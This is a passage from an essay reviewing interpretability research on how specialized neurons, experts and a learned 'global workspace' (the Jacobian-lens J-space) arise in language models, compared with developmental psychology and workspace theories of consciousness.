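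These two tasks already shared about 15 per cent of their neurons before the first update, when the weights were still random. This was 3.6 times the baseline, measured by comparing each task with a similar one that had an adjective before the noun. The overlap hardly changed for the first 17 updates. It then rose in two main jumps, at updates 19 and 80 in one run and at about updates 24 and 75 in the other. In the run with the fuller record, the two tasks shared more than half of their neurons after the second jump.

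The partition didn't move to other layers. In 117 checks, Li and Li found no case in which the average position of a task's neurons shifted by two or more layers. Individual neurons joined and left much more often. In one run, 2,303 neurons belonged to the shared set at some point, and 1,124 of them entered or left it at least three times. Only 165 were members at both update 24 and update 80, but these formed a large part of the set for most of that time. The specialist therefore stayed in roughly the same layers and kept a stable core, while most of its members kept changing.

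Li and Li list eight explanations that their measurements count against:

1. *New neurons replace the old ones all at once.* The two tasks never lost half of their neurons in a single update.
2. *The work migrates to other layers.* Most of the neurons stayed in the first few layers throughout.
3. *Less successful tasks receive no training signal.* The neurons for the adjective task always received at least 59 per cent of the signal that a random set of neurons received.
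4. *The first jump is irreversible.* In one run the overlap later fell to 0.19 and then recovered to 0.30 without any intervention.
5. *Neurons that receive more signal develop larger weights.* The shared neurons received more than twice as much signal as those for the adjective task, but their weights were about the same size.
6. *The first layer detects "these" and the noun as neighbouring words.* Putting a random word between them hardly reduced the number of neurons involved there.
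7. *Tasks in which the words are further apart use deeper layers.* Distance made almost no difference.
8. *The overlap builds up because the tasks use the same nouns.* It didn't grow in the way this would predict.

Li and Li also conclude that interference between tasks can't be the origin of the partition, since part of it existed before any learning. This may be too quick, because the sentences in the two tasks have almost the same form, so even a random network will respond to them similarly. This overlap is hardly specialization, since the network can't yet do either task. Interference might still have contributed to the later jumps, although they found clear signs of conflict between the tasks in only one of the two runs.

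Learning seems to matter for the later growth. At this size, the model made almost no progress on physical reasoning or theory of mind, and the overlap among its physical reasoning tasks stayed at about the level expected between unrelated tasks, apart from a brief burst. The detailed results cover one grammatical construction during at most the first 165 updates, a tiny part of ordinary training. They don't rule out a migration later in training. Zhou and colleagues found that the importance of individual neurons in other models was still changing at that stage.

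### How far this resembles modularization

Karmiloff-Smith's modularization begins with small biases that practice and competition amplify until a circuit specializes. Two models resemble this process, though only in part. In the mixture of experts, a difference of 0.2 between two experts is enough to start them on separate tasks. In Li and Li's model, learning strengthened a pattern that was faint at the start.

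The biases in infants and in networks have different sources. An infant's circuits differ in ways that suit them to particular kinds of input. For example, the future word area is suited to reading by its connections to language regions. The initial difference between two experts is usually random, so the same job can go to a different expert in the next run. The pattern in the language model is closer to the infant's case because it recurred with different random weights. But it seems to come from the similarity of the sentences and the layout of the network, not from any part's suitability for grammar.

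Infants partly choose what they learn from by looking at some things more than others, whereas a language model in pre-training receives whatever text engineers collect, in the order they set. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight based on how the model's predictions differ from the words that actually came next. Brains may approximate this calculation, but nobody has shown that they do, and a child learning to speak is rarely given the right answer for every word.

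Brain development and model training differ most in how they end. Karmiloff-Smith thought that a child's circuits become more specialized and less flexible through their own activity, and the monkeys raised without faces never fully caught up. A language model's weights stop changing when engineers stop training it, and training can resume later.

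## How separate the specialized parts of trained networks are

Researchers can examine a trained language model far more thoroughly than a brain, because they can record every neuron at once, change any neuron's activity and rerun the same sentence. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used this access to find out whether such models divide their work as the human brain does. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In humans, each of these domains relies mainly on a different brain network. The models are not mixtures of experts, so their design has no built-in compartment for any of the four domains.

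Like most language models, these are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which fetch information from earlier words in the text, and a block of neurons, which processes the result. Han and colleagues studied the neurons.

### How attribution patching finds a task's neurons

Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". In one of the social tasks, Ali wins a competition in the first prompt and loses it in the second, so the right answer changes from "joyful" to "sad". The researchers kept only the pairs for which a model got both answers right.

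The direct way to measure a neuron's contribution is to run one prompt, give the neuron the activity it had on the other prompt, and see how far the answer shifts. These models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons, so testing them one by one would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

1. Run both prompts and record each neuron's activity at the last position before the answer.
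2. Calculate a slope for each neuron, which is how fast the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one would rise if the neuron became slightly more active.
3. Multiply the slope by the difference between the neuron's activity on the first prompt and its activity on the second.
4. Add up these scores over all the pairs in the task, and keep the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest totals.

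Suppose a neuron's activity is 2.0 for the prompt with "keys" and 0.5 for the one with "key", and its slope is 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. Another neuron may distinguish the two nouns more sharply, with activities of 3.0 and 0.5, but if its slope is 0.01, its score is only 0.025, because it barely affects the choice of verb. The method assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activity, which is only roughly true, so Han and colleagues also checked the results by changing the neurons' activity directly.

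### Separate neurons in the same layers

The researchers measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both tasks' lists by the number on at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If each list has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 457 neurons in the first case and 117 in the second. The difference appeared in all six models. When a program sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four domains.

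The researchers then disturbed the neurons for one task while the model did another. For example, a model might add 86 and 15 while its neurons for matching verbs to subjects were given the activity they would have had for 86 plus 16. If those neurons also matter for addition, the answer should tend to shift from 101 to 102. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

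| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

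Formal reasoning supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs, so it strongly influences the average loss of 25.9 points. If each domain counts equally, the losses are about 19 points within domains and 2.4 across them, still a big difference. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in losses was not statistically reliable.

The neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same middle-to-late layers, although many language neurons are also in the early layers. Units within a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so a layer has no separate regions for physics and people. The learned specialization can be located only to within a range of layers. A specialist can therefore have mostly its own neurons without occupying a separate place, much as the immune cells that recognize measles are spread through the body.

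### The GPT-2 comparison and the controls for meaning

The pattern could come from how the researchers wrote the prompts, so they ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an older model with only 124 million weights. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both prompts right, so guessing would give 25 per cent. GPT-2 scored 77 per cent in language but between 3 and 9 per cent in the other domains, because it usually preferred the same answer to both prompts. Its neurons separated the language tasks from the rest, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

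Han and colleagues conclude that the four groups appear only in models that can do the tasks. The comparison supports this, though GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and differs from them in many other ways. One of the large models early in its training would be a closer comparison.

The overlap in neurons could also reflect vocabulary, since physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention feelings. The researchers therefore grouped the tasks again by how similar their prompts were in wording or meaning. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance, grouping the tasks by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best of four measures of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict.

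Shared format is harder to rule out as an explanation. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, two solved examples followed by a question, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. Some of the shared neurons may therefore respond to the template rather than to physics, although the similarity measures should have partly reflected this overlap in format.

### How much depends on the strongest neurons

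The separation is much clearer among the highest-scoring neurons than among the rest. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with longer and shorter lists of neurons. The losses below come from one model with 32 billion parameters and give each domain equal weight.

| Share of neurons on each list | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
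| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Longer lists of neurons overlap more by chance, but the losses also suggest that domains share neurons. When each list contains 5 per cent of the neurons, disturbing those listed for one domain considerably harms the others. Each specialist seems to have a small core of its own within a much larger population of neurons that several domains use.

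Even the overlap of 3.0 per cent is too large to be due to chance. The two lists share 117 neurons, whereas two random lists of 2,000 drawn from 2 million would share about two, or about ten if both came from the same fifth of the layers. Nobody has established what the shared neurons do, but some may help turn a conclusion into an answer, which every task requires.

The losses also depend on the kind of damage. Activity taken from the other prompt pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. When the researchers set the neurons to zero in the same model, the loss within the language domain was 8.5 points instead of 19.6, and the loss within formal reasoning was 6.2 instead of 32.9. Silencing neurons in this way is closer to what a stroke does. The listed neurons can evidently sway the answer, but the model keeps most of its ability without them.

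### Why selective damage doesn't show encapsulation

An experiment of this kind shows what a group of neurons contributes to, but not what information the group uses. If a fire in a company's tax office delays only the tax returns, its staff may still use the sales reports.

In a transformer, one part can easily use the results of another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the residual stream, a shared channel that runs through the whole model. Every attention head and block of neurons reads from this channel and adds its output to it. Whatever an early layer adds is therefore available to all later layers, whatever its subject.

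A neuron's weights determine which patterns affect it, so most of what is available may still have no effect on it. Training could therefore produce encapsulated specialists even here. Han and colleagues did not test for encapsulation, and they expect the domains to cooperate. For example, predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may take logic, an understanding of motives and some knowledge of how bullets travel. The researchers leave it to future work to trace how the language neurons pass information to the others.

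Some attention heads are open to information about the task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three facts about which points in a diagram had arrows between them, then asked whether a particular arrow was present. In two models, they then altered an early internal state to resemble the one that a question about a different arrow would produce. Although the prompt stayed the same, the models answered the other question, and the same later heads responded to different facts.

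Heads' effects on one another also changed with the task. In one small model, asking a different question about the same facts more than doubled one head's influence on another and reduced its influence on a later point in the residual stream by about a fifth. This resembles Anderson's view that a brain region works with different regions in different tasks.

### Components that serve many tasks

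Earlier research on how tasks share components in language models dealt mainly with attention heads. In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared two tasks in a version of GPT-2. In one, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In the other, it names the colour of an object from a list. For each task they identified a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the model's performance. According to Li and Subramani, the two circuits shared 78 per cent of their attention heads.

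Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, compared the circuits for ten operations on strings of symbols. Similar operations had overlapping circuits, and the researchers could combine circuits to perform more complex operations. Such results suggest that networks use a common method for tasks with common components. But *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out that these results show only that reuse can occur, so researchers should not assume either its presence or its absence in a new case.

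Li and Subramani asked whether the components shared between tasks are just the ones every task needs. They studied six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion weights. For each task, they found one circuit made of whole components (attention heads and blocks of neurons) and another made of single neurons.

| | Whole components | Single neurons |
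|---|---|---|
| Number in a model | 234 to 1,188 | About 229,000 to 350,000 |
| Typical share of one example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost when the researchers disabled a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Disabling the components for one task harmed a second, unrelated task about as much as disabling the second task's own components. In one model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were blocks of neurons. A block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share it while using different neurons, just as two functions can share a cube of tissue in a brain scan.

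The single neurons were much more specific to a task, which agrees with Han and colleagues' results, but they varied widely from one example to the next. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over hundreds of examples, so their list for addition may be a pool of neurons, with a different subset used for each sum.

The choice of method also affects which components are included in a circuit. Li and Subramani used two standard methods and found that the two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23 per cent on average. With one of these methods, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent.

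### Functions in combinations of neurons

A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to combinations of different things. A neuron on the list for arithmetic might also respond to recipes or French verbs, which were not among the 46 tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo argued in 2024 that recurrent networks trained on many tasks reuse "dynamical motifs" across those tasks. These motifs are recurring patterns in how activity changes over time. For example, a motif that keeps a direction in memory could serve every task that involves a delay.

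*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* describes three ways a network could keep two functions separate. The two functions could use different units. They could use orthogonal combinations of the same units, which a rotation of the axes would separate. Or they could use non-orthogonal combinations, which only a more general linear transformation would separate.

Suppose two units have activities *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, and one function depends on their sum and the other on their difference. An experimenter can remove only the sum by setting *x* to 0.5 and *y* to −0.5, which leaves the difference at 1. If the second function instead depends only on *x*, the two functions are no longer at right angles, but the experimenter can still remove only the sum by leaving *x* at 3 and setting *y* to −3.

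The researchers used this idea to separate two of the 11 tasks their recurrent networks had learned. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to choose the stronger of two stimuli. They removed one function at a time and measured the loss on both tasks. Their index is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with a minimum of zero. If the intended losses are 50 and 45 points and the unintended ones are 5 and 8, the index is 0.45 − 0.08, or 0.37.

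Individual units had looked unspecialized in the networks with outputs between −1 and +1. For these networks, the index was 0.00 when the researchers removed single units, 0.37 with a rotation, and 0.47 with the more general transformation. Functional specialization therefore does not require dedicated hardware in the ordinary sense.

A flexible enough transformation might create a separation that wasn't there. The researchers tested for this in networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. The transformation they fitted to the task scored 0.26, while random transformations with the same flexibility scored about 0.001 and transformations fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01.

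Choosing the stronger of two stimuli involves much the same work whether they appear together or one after the other, and the method found little separation between these two tasks. The best index for the pair was only 0.05, as one would expect if they share a motif.

The evidence from language models is less direct. One set of combinations mostly reflected a sentence's grammar, and another mostly reflected its meaning. The researchers tested these sets by checking which sentences had similar patterns, but did not remove either set to see what the model could no longer do. The result shows that information about grammar and meaning can be separated in the model, but not that the model uses them separately.

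### What experts specialize in

*The Expert Strikes Back* argues that experts specialize in narrow operations, based partly on an attempt to label hundreds of them automatically. For each expert, a language model read the 20 passages in which the expert contributed most strongly and described the expert's role in one sentence. A second language model then used the description to pick out new passages in which the expert was active, usually with good accuracy.

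One expert helped complete chemical names after endings such as "-amine", and another closed brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. A third responded to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. A fourth dealt with the rules of role-playing games and could expand "DR" into "Damage Reduction".

The researchers tested the labels with sentences written to activate particular experts. The predicted expert was usually among the eight that most promoted the expected word. In 80 per cent of cases where a sentence was meant for another expert, the gate didn't select the expert being tested. But the labels are based on the passages where each expert is most active, and its work may be less distinctive elsewhere.

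The neurons inside experts also tend to be more specialized than those in ordinary models. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, a single neuron in an expert often indicated almost perfectly whether a concept was present. In ordinary models, it usually took several neurons to do as well.

*The Illusion of Specialization* emphasizes how much different subjects share the same experts. The researchers looked at which experts the gate favoured in three models for exam questions in nine subject areas. In the layers they describe in detail, two to five experts together received 30 to 70 per cent of the gate's total weight, whatever the subject. These "standing committees" often handled words such as "the" and "which", while technical terms went to a changing set of other experts.

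Suppressing the committee in any one of the layers the researchers highlight cut one model's share of correct answers from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent. They did not compare this with suppressing an equal number of other experts, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from suppressing the committee in particular. They also recorded which experts the gate selected mainly at the last token of each question. If the questions all ended in the same way, the model would have been doing similar work at that point, which could make the experts look less specialized by subject than they are.

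Experts can also specialize by language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how much weight the gate gave each expert for Hebrew and for English. In a Nemotron model, 94 of 128 experts showed no clear preference, 18 favoured Hebrew and 16 favoured English. In a Qwen model, 56 per cent of experts favoured one language or the other. These figures are averages over all the layers, but experts with the same number in different layers have no special connection, so the averages may hide preferences that differ from layer to layer.

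In the same layer, a few experts can do work that almost every sentence needs, while the rest are used only for narrow kinds of input, such as brackets or text about Iranian counties.

### How many specialists there are

The number of specialists in a model depends on which units one counts. If one counts whole components, Li and Subramani's six tasks seem to use one general-purpose system. If one counts neurons, there are about five specialists, since only the two sets of science questions overlap much in the neurons they use. If every expert counts as a specialist, a model with 64 experts in each of 16 layers has 1,024 specialists.

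Han and colleagues set their program to produce four groups, so the groups it found also partly reflect that choice. A finer division would probably have separated some kinds of formal reasoning, such as arithmetic and code. It is still informative that the groups matched the four human domains, because the program could have formed four quite different ones.

The best unit depends on the purpose. For an engineer who wants to change one ability without harming others, a whole block of neurons is too large, because altering it would affect nearly every task. For workspace theory, a unit must be able to do a recognizable job, such as analysing syntax, and pass on the result. A single neuron usually does too little and a whole block does too many jobs, so the best candidates are groups or combinations of neurons. The boundaries between them are a matter of degree.

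## Global workspaces whose specialists were learned

In 2021 VanRullen and Kanai published a plan for joining separately trained networks through a global workspace. An engineer might start with one network that recognizes objects in pictures and another that processes text. Each encodes its input as a list of numbers that the other can't use. The engineer then adds a shared space and trains translators to carry information into and out of it.

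Much of this training can do without matched examples, such as pictures with captions. The code for a picture goes through the workspace into the text network's format and back again, and training reduces the difference between the code that returns and the original:

error = |*x* − *B*(*A*(*x*))|²

Here *x* is the picture's code, *A* translates it into the text format, and *B* translates it back. If *x* is (2, 1) and the round trip returns (1.5, 1), the error is 0.25. A low error doesn't prove the translation is right, because *A* could translate every cat as "dog" while *B* translates "dog" back into a cat. A few captioned pictures would reveal the mistake.

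Goyal and colleagues, also in 2021, trained the specialists and the workspace together. Their specialists compete to write in the workspace's few slots. Suppose five specialists get scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −1 for how well their information matches a slot's query, and only two may write. The first then supplies 62 per cent of the new content, the second 38 per cent and the others nothing. All five can read the result. The engineers choose the number of specialists and slots, but training to reduce error on the final task determines what each specialist does. Goyal and colleagues argued that limited capacity encourages specialization, which fits Béna and Goodman's results on scarce connections.

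Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) studied how a network learns to use specialists in the right order. Their system adds two numbers with an input module, an output module and an increment module that can only add one. To add 3 and 2, it can bring 3 into the workspace, send it through the increment module twice and pass the result to the output module. A separate network, the controller, learns this sequence. In the first version, they built the modules by hand. In the second, they trained the increment module and the modules that represent images of handwritten digits.

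| | What the engineers fix | What training determines |
|---|---|---|
| VanRullen and Kanai | The specialists and their jobs, before the workspace exists | The translations into and out of the workspace |
| Goyal and colleagues | The number of specialists and slots, and the rule for competition | What each specialist does, writes and reads |
| Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, first version | Three complete modules | The order in which the controller uses them |
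| Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, second version | The role of each module | The order, the codes for digits and how to add one |

A hand-made module is the closest thing in these systems to an innate specialist. The second version of the addition system replaced the hand-made module with a learned one, which did the same job through the same kind of workspace. We would expect this result if a specialist's origin makes no difference.

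### Whether the modules use the broadcast

Researchers have usually judged designed workspaces by how well the network performs and how much worse it does without the workspace. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, point out that neither test shows what a module does with the information it receives. A module might combine a message with its own knowledge or just pass on an answer another module has already worked out.

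To tell these apart, they built a small language model with 6.9 million weights and four modules. One module receives only records of who holds which object, another receives only records of where people are, and the other two receive no records. Answering "Where is the football?" requires first identifying who holds the football and then locating that person, so information must cross the workspace.

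Suppose that Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The experimenters run the first story but replace the message from the module that knows who holds what with its message from the second. There are three likely answers:

1. *Room:* the location module ignored the new message.
2. *Kitchen:* the message already contained the second story's answer, and the location module relayed it.
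3. *Hospital:* the message named Bill, and the location module looked him up in its own records.

The model gave the third kind of answer in 97 per cent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 per cent when no message was replaced. When He and Wu left the new message in place but restored the location module's original query to its memory, the original output returned in all but one case. The broadcast evidently determined whose record the module retrieved. In another version, one message went to three modules, which held records of people's locations, colours and access rights. All three combined it correctly with their own records in 84 per cent of cases.

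Other models with workspaces behaved differently. Two had the same architecture but different training data. One relayed the answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other combined the message with its own records in all 512. Both failed without the workspace. In a third design, a single module could read all the records, and removing everything the modules received from the broadcast left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct. A network can therefore have parallel modules, competition and a broadcast that its modules barely use.

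The designers set each reading module's subject by controlling which records it could see, but training determined whether the module combined, relayed or ignored what it received. This is a reason to examine what a trained specialist does instead of assuming it does what its designers intended.

### One language model in several roles

A language agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue goals over time. It stores information such as observations and plans as text, and repeatedly uses the model to process it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that if workspace theory is true, language agents are either conscious already or easy to make conscious. In their design, one language model does the work of the perception, belief and planning modules. The modules differ in the text they store and in the code that determines how to prompt the model and where to send its output.

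These modules share a model, but they are distinct by Ritchie and Carruthers's standard, because deleting the stored beliefs would damage the belief module and leave perception largely intact. The modules also do not have to take turns using the model, as they might if they shared a circuit in a brain, because a computer can run several copies of the model at once.

It's less clear that the agent's modules are *specialists*. An office may have two departments, complaints and invoices, but only one clerk, who works in each for half the day using its files and instructions. She can do either job. Similarly, if someone swapped the code and stored text of the planning and perception modules, the modules would swap jobs. Dehaene and Naccache think the human workspace lets processors share their expertise. In this agent, each module already has the others' expertise and lacks only their code and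 stored text.

I think these modules meet the first workspace condition, but only weakly. Each does one kind of work and can run in parallel with the rest, and neither list of conditions requires them to have different abilities. Engineers assign the modules their jobs, but the skill to do them comes from training. There may be more specialization inside the language model than between the agent's modules, since Han and colleagues found that different kinds of reasoning depend on partly separate neurons.

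### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) searched trained language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a workspace that nobody had designed. Psychologists usually treat being able to report something as a sign of being conscious of it, so the researchers began with representations that a model is disposed to put into words, whether or not it does. They call the set of these representations the J-space.

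At each layer and each position in a text, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in this state would affect the final layer's state, both at the same position and at later ones. A table of such slopes is called a Jacobian. They averaged the tables over positions and a thousand prompts to get one table for each layer:

*J* = average of [∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) ÷ ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*)], for *t*′ at or after *t*

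They could then translate any internal state into a ranked list of words:

word scores = softmax[*W* × norm(*J* × *h*)]

The model itself uses *W* to turn its final state into a score for each token. The "norm" step rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The whole procedure is called the Jacobian lens.

Averaging a pattern's effect across contexts separates a general disposition to say a word from an effect that depends on the context. Suppose strengthening one internal pattern raises the score for "spider" by 0.9 in a story, 0.5 in a quiz and 0.1 in a recipe, for an average of 0.5. Another pattern might raise it by 1.2 in the story, lower it by 1.0 in the quiz and raise it by 0.1 in the recipe. Its average is only 0.1, although it has the larger effect in the story.

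The lens gives each token its own direction in the model's space of internal states. A state belongs to the J-space if it is a sum of positive multiples of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The lens can easily miss a concept that has no single-token name, such as "prompt injection", so Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-space as an approximation of the model's real workspace.

### What changed when researchers swapped or removed contents

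One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At the middle layers, the lens shows the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the state unchanged. If the state contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it would contain 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

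In 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept for another produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5. The model seems to have used the concept to work out the answer, because swapping the concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers did. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for a concept such as "ant" already contains some of the answer, "6".

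To test for broadcast, the researchers made the same swap in prompts that asked different things about one subject. When they replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the swap's strength raised that to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. One concept can therefore serve several operations, though the method often fails to show it.

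The J-space component accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance in a typical concept's representation, but it had most of the effect on what the model reported. When the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category and swapped only this component with another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they swapped the rest of the representation instead, this happened in 5 per cent.

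Some processes did not use the swapped contents. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The process that continues the text therefore resembles one of Baars's specialists.

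The process also looks somewhat encapsulated, like the one behind the Müller-Lyer illusion. But the researchers made the swap only in the words of the question, and the passage was still in Spanish. The experiment shows that the process did not rely on the altered information, though it may still have been able to use it.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to say next. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step almost to zero. The model could still classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical and find answers in a passage, but it became much worse at analogies, translation and writing sonnets. Calling this a loss of "higher-order cognitive functions", as Anthropic's summary for general readers does, is a little too strong,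 because the model did much better on mathematical problems when it could write out its steps.

### A workspace spread over ordinary neurons

The J-space acts as a workspace only in a band of layers that begins about a third of the way through the model and ends shortly before the last layer. About 25 of its directions are active at once, but many are near-synonyms or share a topic. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any moment.

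Gurnee and colleagues also found attention heads that seem to specialize in copying J-space contents from one position to another. When they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, it correctly named the implanted concept in 54 per cent of trials at the most effective implantation strength. The rate fell to 9 per cent when they disabled the top 1 per cent of these heads. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not lower it.

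The workspace was already present before post-training, so learning to predict text was enough to produce it. Post-training then added the point of view of Claude's assistant character, including reactions to what the user says. The researchers don't know how early in pre-training the workspace appears.

They acknowledge that they have not shown processing outside the J-space to consist of "clearly encapsulated modules that serve specific functions", and they note that a transformer has no obviously separable input processors. The broadcast also runs forward through the layers, whereas in the brain it circulates in loops.

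### Whether it is the workspace of the theory

Dehaene and Naccache welcome the fact that this workspace came from training rather than design. They suggest that a global workspace may be a universal solution for flexible processing, which brains and artificial networks both reach when they have to chain steps of reasoning and report on their own processing. If so, learned specialists would be common. But their claim that training separated encapsulated modules from a workspace goes further than the experiments, which provide much better evidence for the workspace than for the modules.

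Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious in their other comparisons. They doubted at first that the J-space had anything like ignition, the sudden all-or-none activity that marks conscious access in the brain. They then fed the model blends of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from the start of the workspace band the model mostly settled on one country.

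Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a test related to the Stroop task. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the implied country, but when asked for a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often. This is a good parallel to the human workspace, which people need to override a habitual response.

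Butlin, Shiller and colleagues ask what the word "workspace" adds to the findings. They separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. *A privileged set:* the model can use some representations for report and flexible reasoning.
2. *A privileged stream:* those representations form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has.
3. *A full workspace:* the stream also connects specialized modules and sends the same information to all of them.

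They find the evidence for the first claim strong. Earlier contents of the J-space influence later ones, and some heads preferentially carry its contents, which gives the second claim some support. But the representations might still be a mixed collection, with some accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, through separate mechanisms. The lens selects directions by their effect on later words, so it's not surprising that many of them have wide effects.

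The third claim also faces a difficulty about broadcast. In the usual version of the theory, many computations never receive the broadcast directly but take place inside modules that do, just as a company can inform all its departments without writing to every employee. If the company has no departments, a message that reaches much of the staff isn't clearly a message to the whole company. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues say it is less clear what would count as global broadcast in a model made of many overlapping circuits. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's weaker condition, that the broadcast reach "sufficiently many" modules, doesn't solve this, because applying it still requires deciding what counts as a module.

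I don't think this makes the comparison worthless, because the J-space has wide effects even if no one can count the receivers. But if specialists have fuzzy boundaries, as the neuron ablation experiments suggest, how global a broadcast is may also be a matter of degree.

### Nanda's replication

Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They calculated the lens from 25 short prompts instead of a thousand. The results were mixed:

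| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping a word the model was about to report | A weak effect in the expected direction |
| Comparing the lens across layers | Similar bands of layers, but less distinct |
| Asking the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Tests with several languages and with typing errors | Successful |
| Questions with an unspoken intermediate step | Unclear |
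| Poetry and arithmetic | Not replicated |

On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. The model may represent Paris as roughly "France" plus "capital city", in which case it doesn't need to work out the country before the capital. He thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic could be due to mistakes by his team or to the model's weaker abilities. He accepts that models have a shared working memory but takes no strong position on whether it is a global workspace.

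He also suggests why training would produce one. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which will be useful. Many later circuits might need "basketball", and many other names might lead to it. It is therefore efficient for all of them to use the same direction for the concept, much as programmers agree on a format for exchanging data, though which direction they use hardly matters.

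The direction for *saying* "basketball" is a natural choice because it is the same in every context. If each training example pushes the circuits partly towards that direction and partly towards arbitrary others, the arbitrary parts tend to cancel over many examples. Gradient descent could therefore give learned specialists a shared code without a designer. A circuit that passes its result to only one other circuit would not need the shared code, which may be why so much of the model's processing stays outside the J-space.

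### What the lens reveals about relations and pictures

A list of active concepts may leave out how they are related. The concepts "dog", "man" and "bite" are the same whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) describes a test of whether the J-space also contains roles, such as who bites and who is bitten. Intervening on the J-space did not change how models assigned these roles, though in two of three models it had a narrow effect on what the model said about them. Control experiments detected effects where they existed, so a weak method is unlikely to explain why role assignment did not change.

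If this result is right, specialists can't get information about who did what to whom from the J-space alone. That information must reach the rest of the model some other way, or through a part of the workspace that the lens misses. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues had already suggested that a model's true workspace might have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on, neither with its own token.

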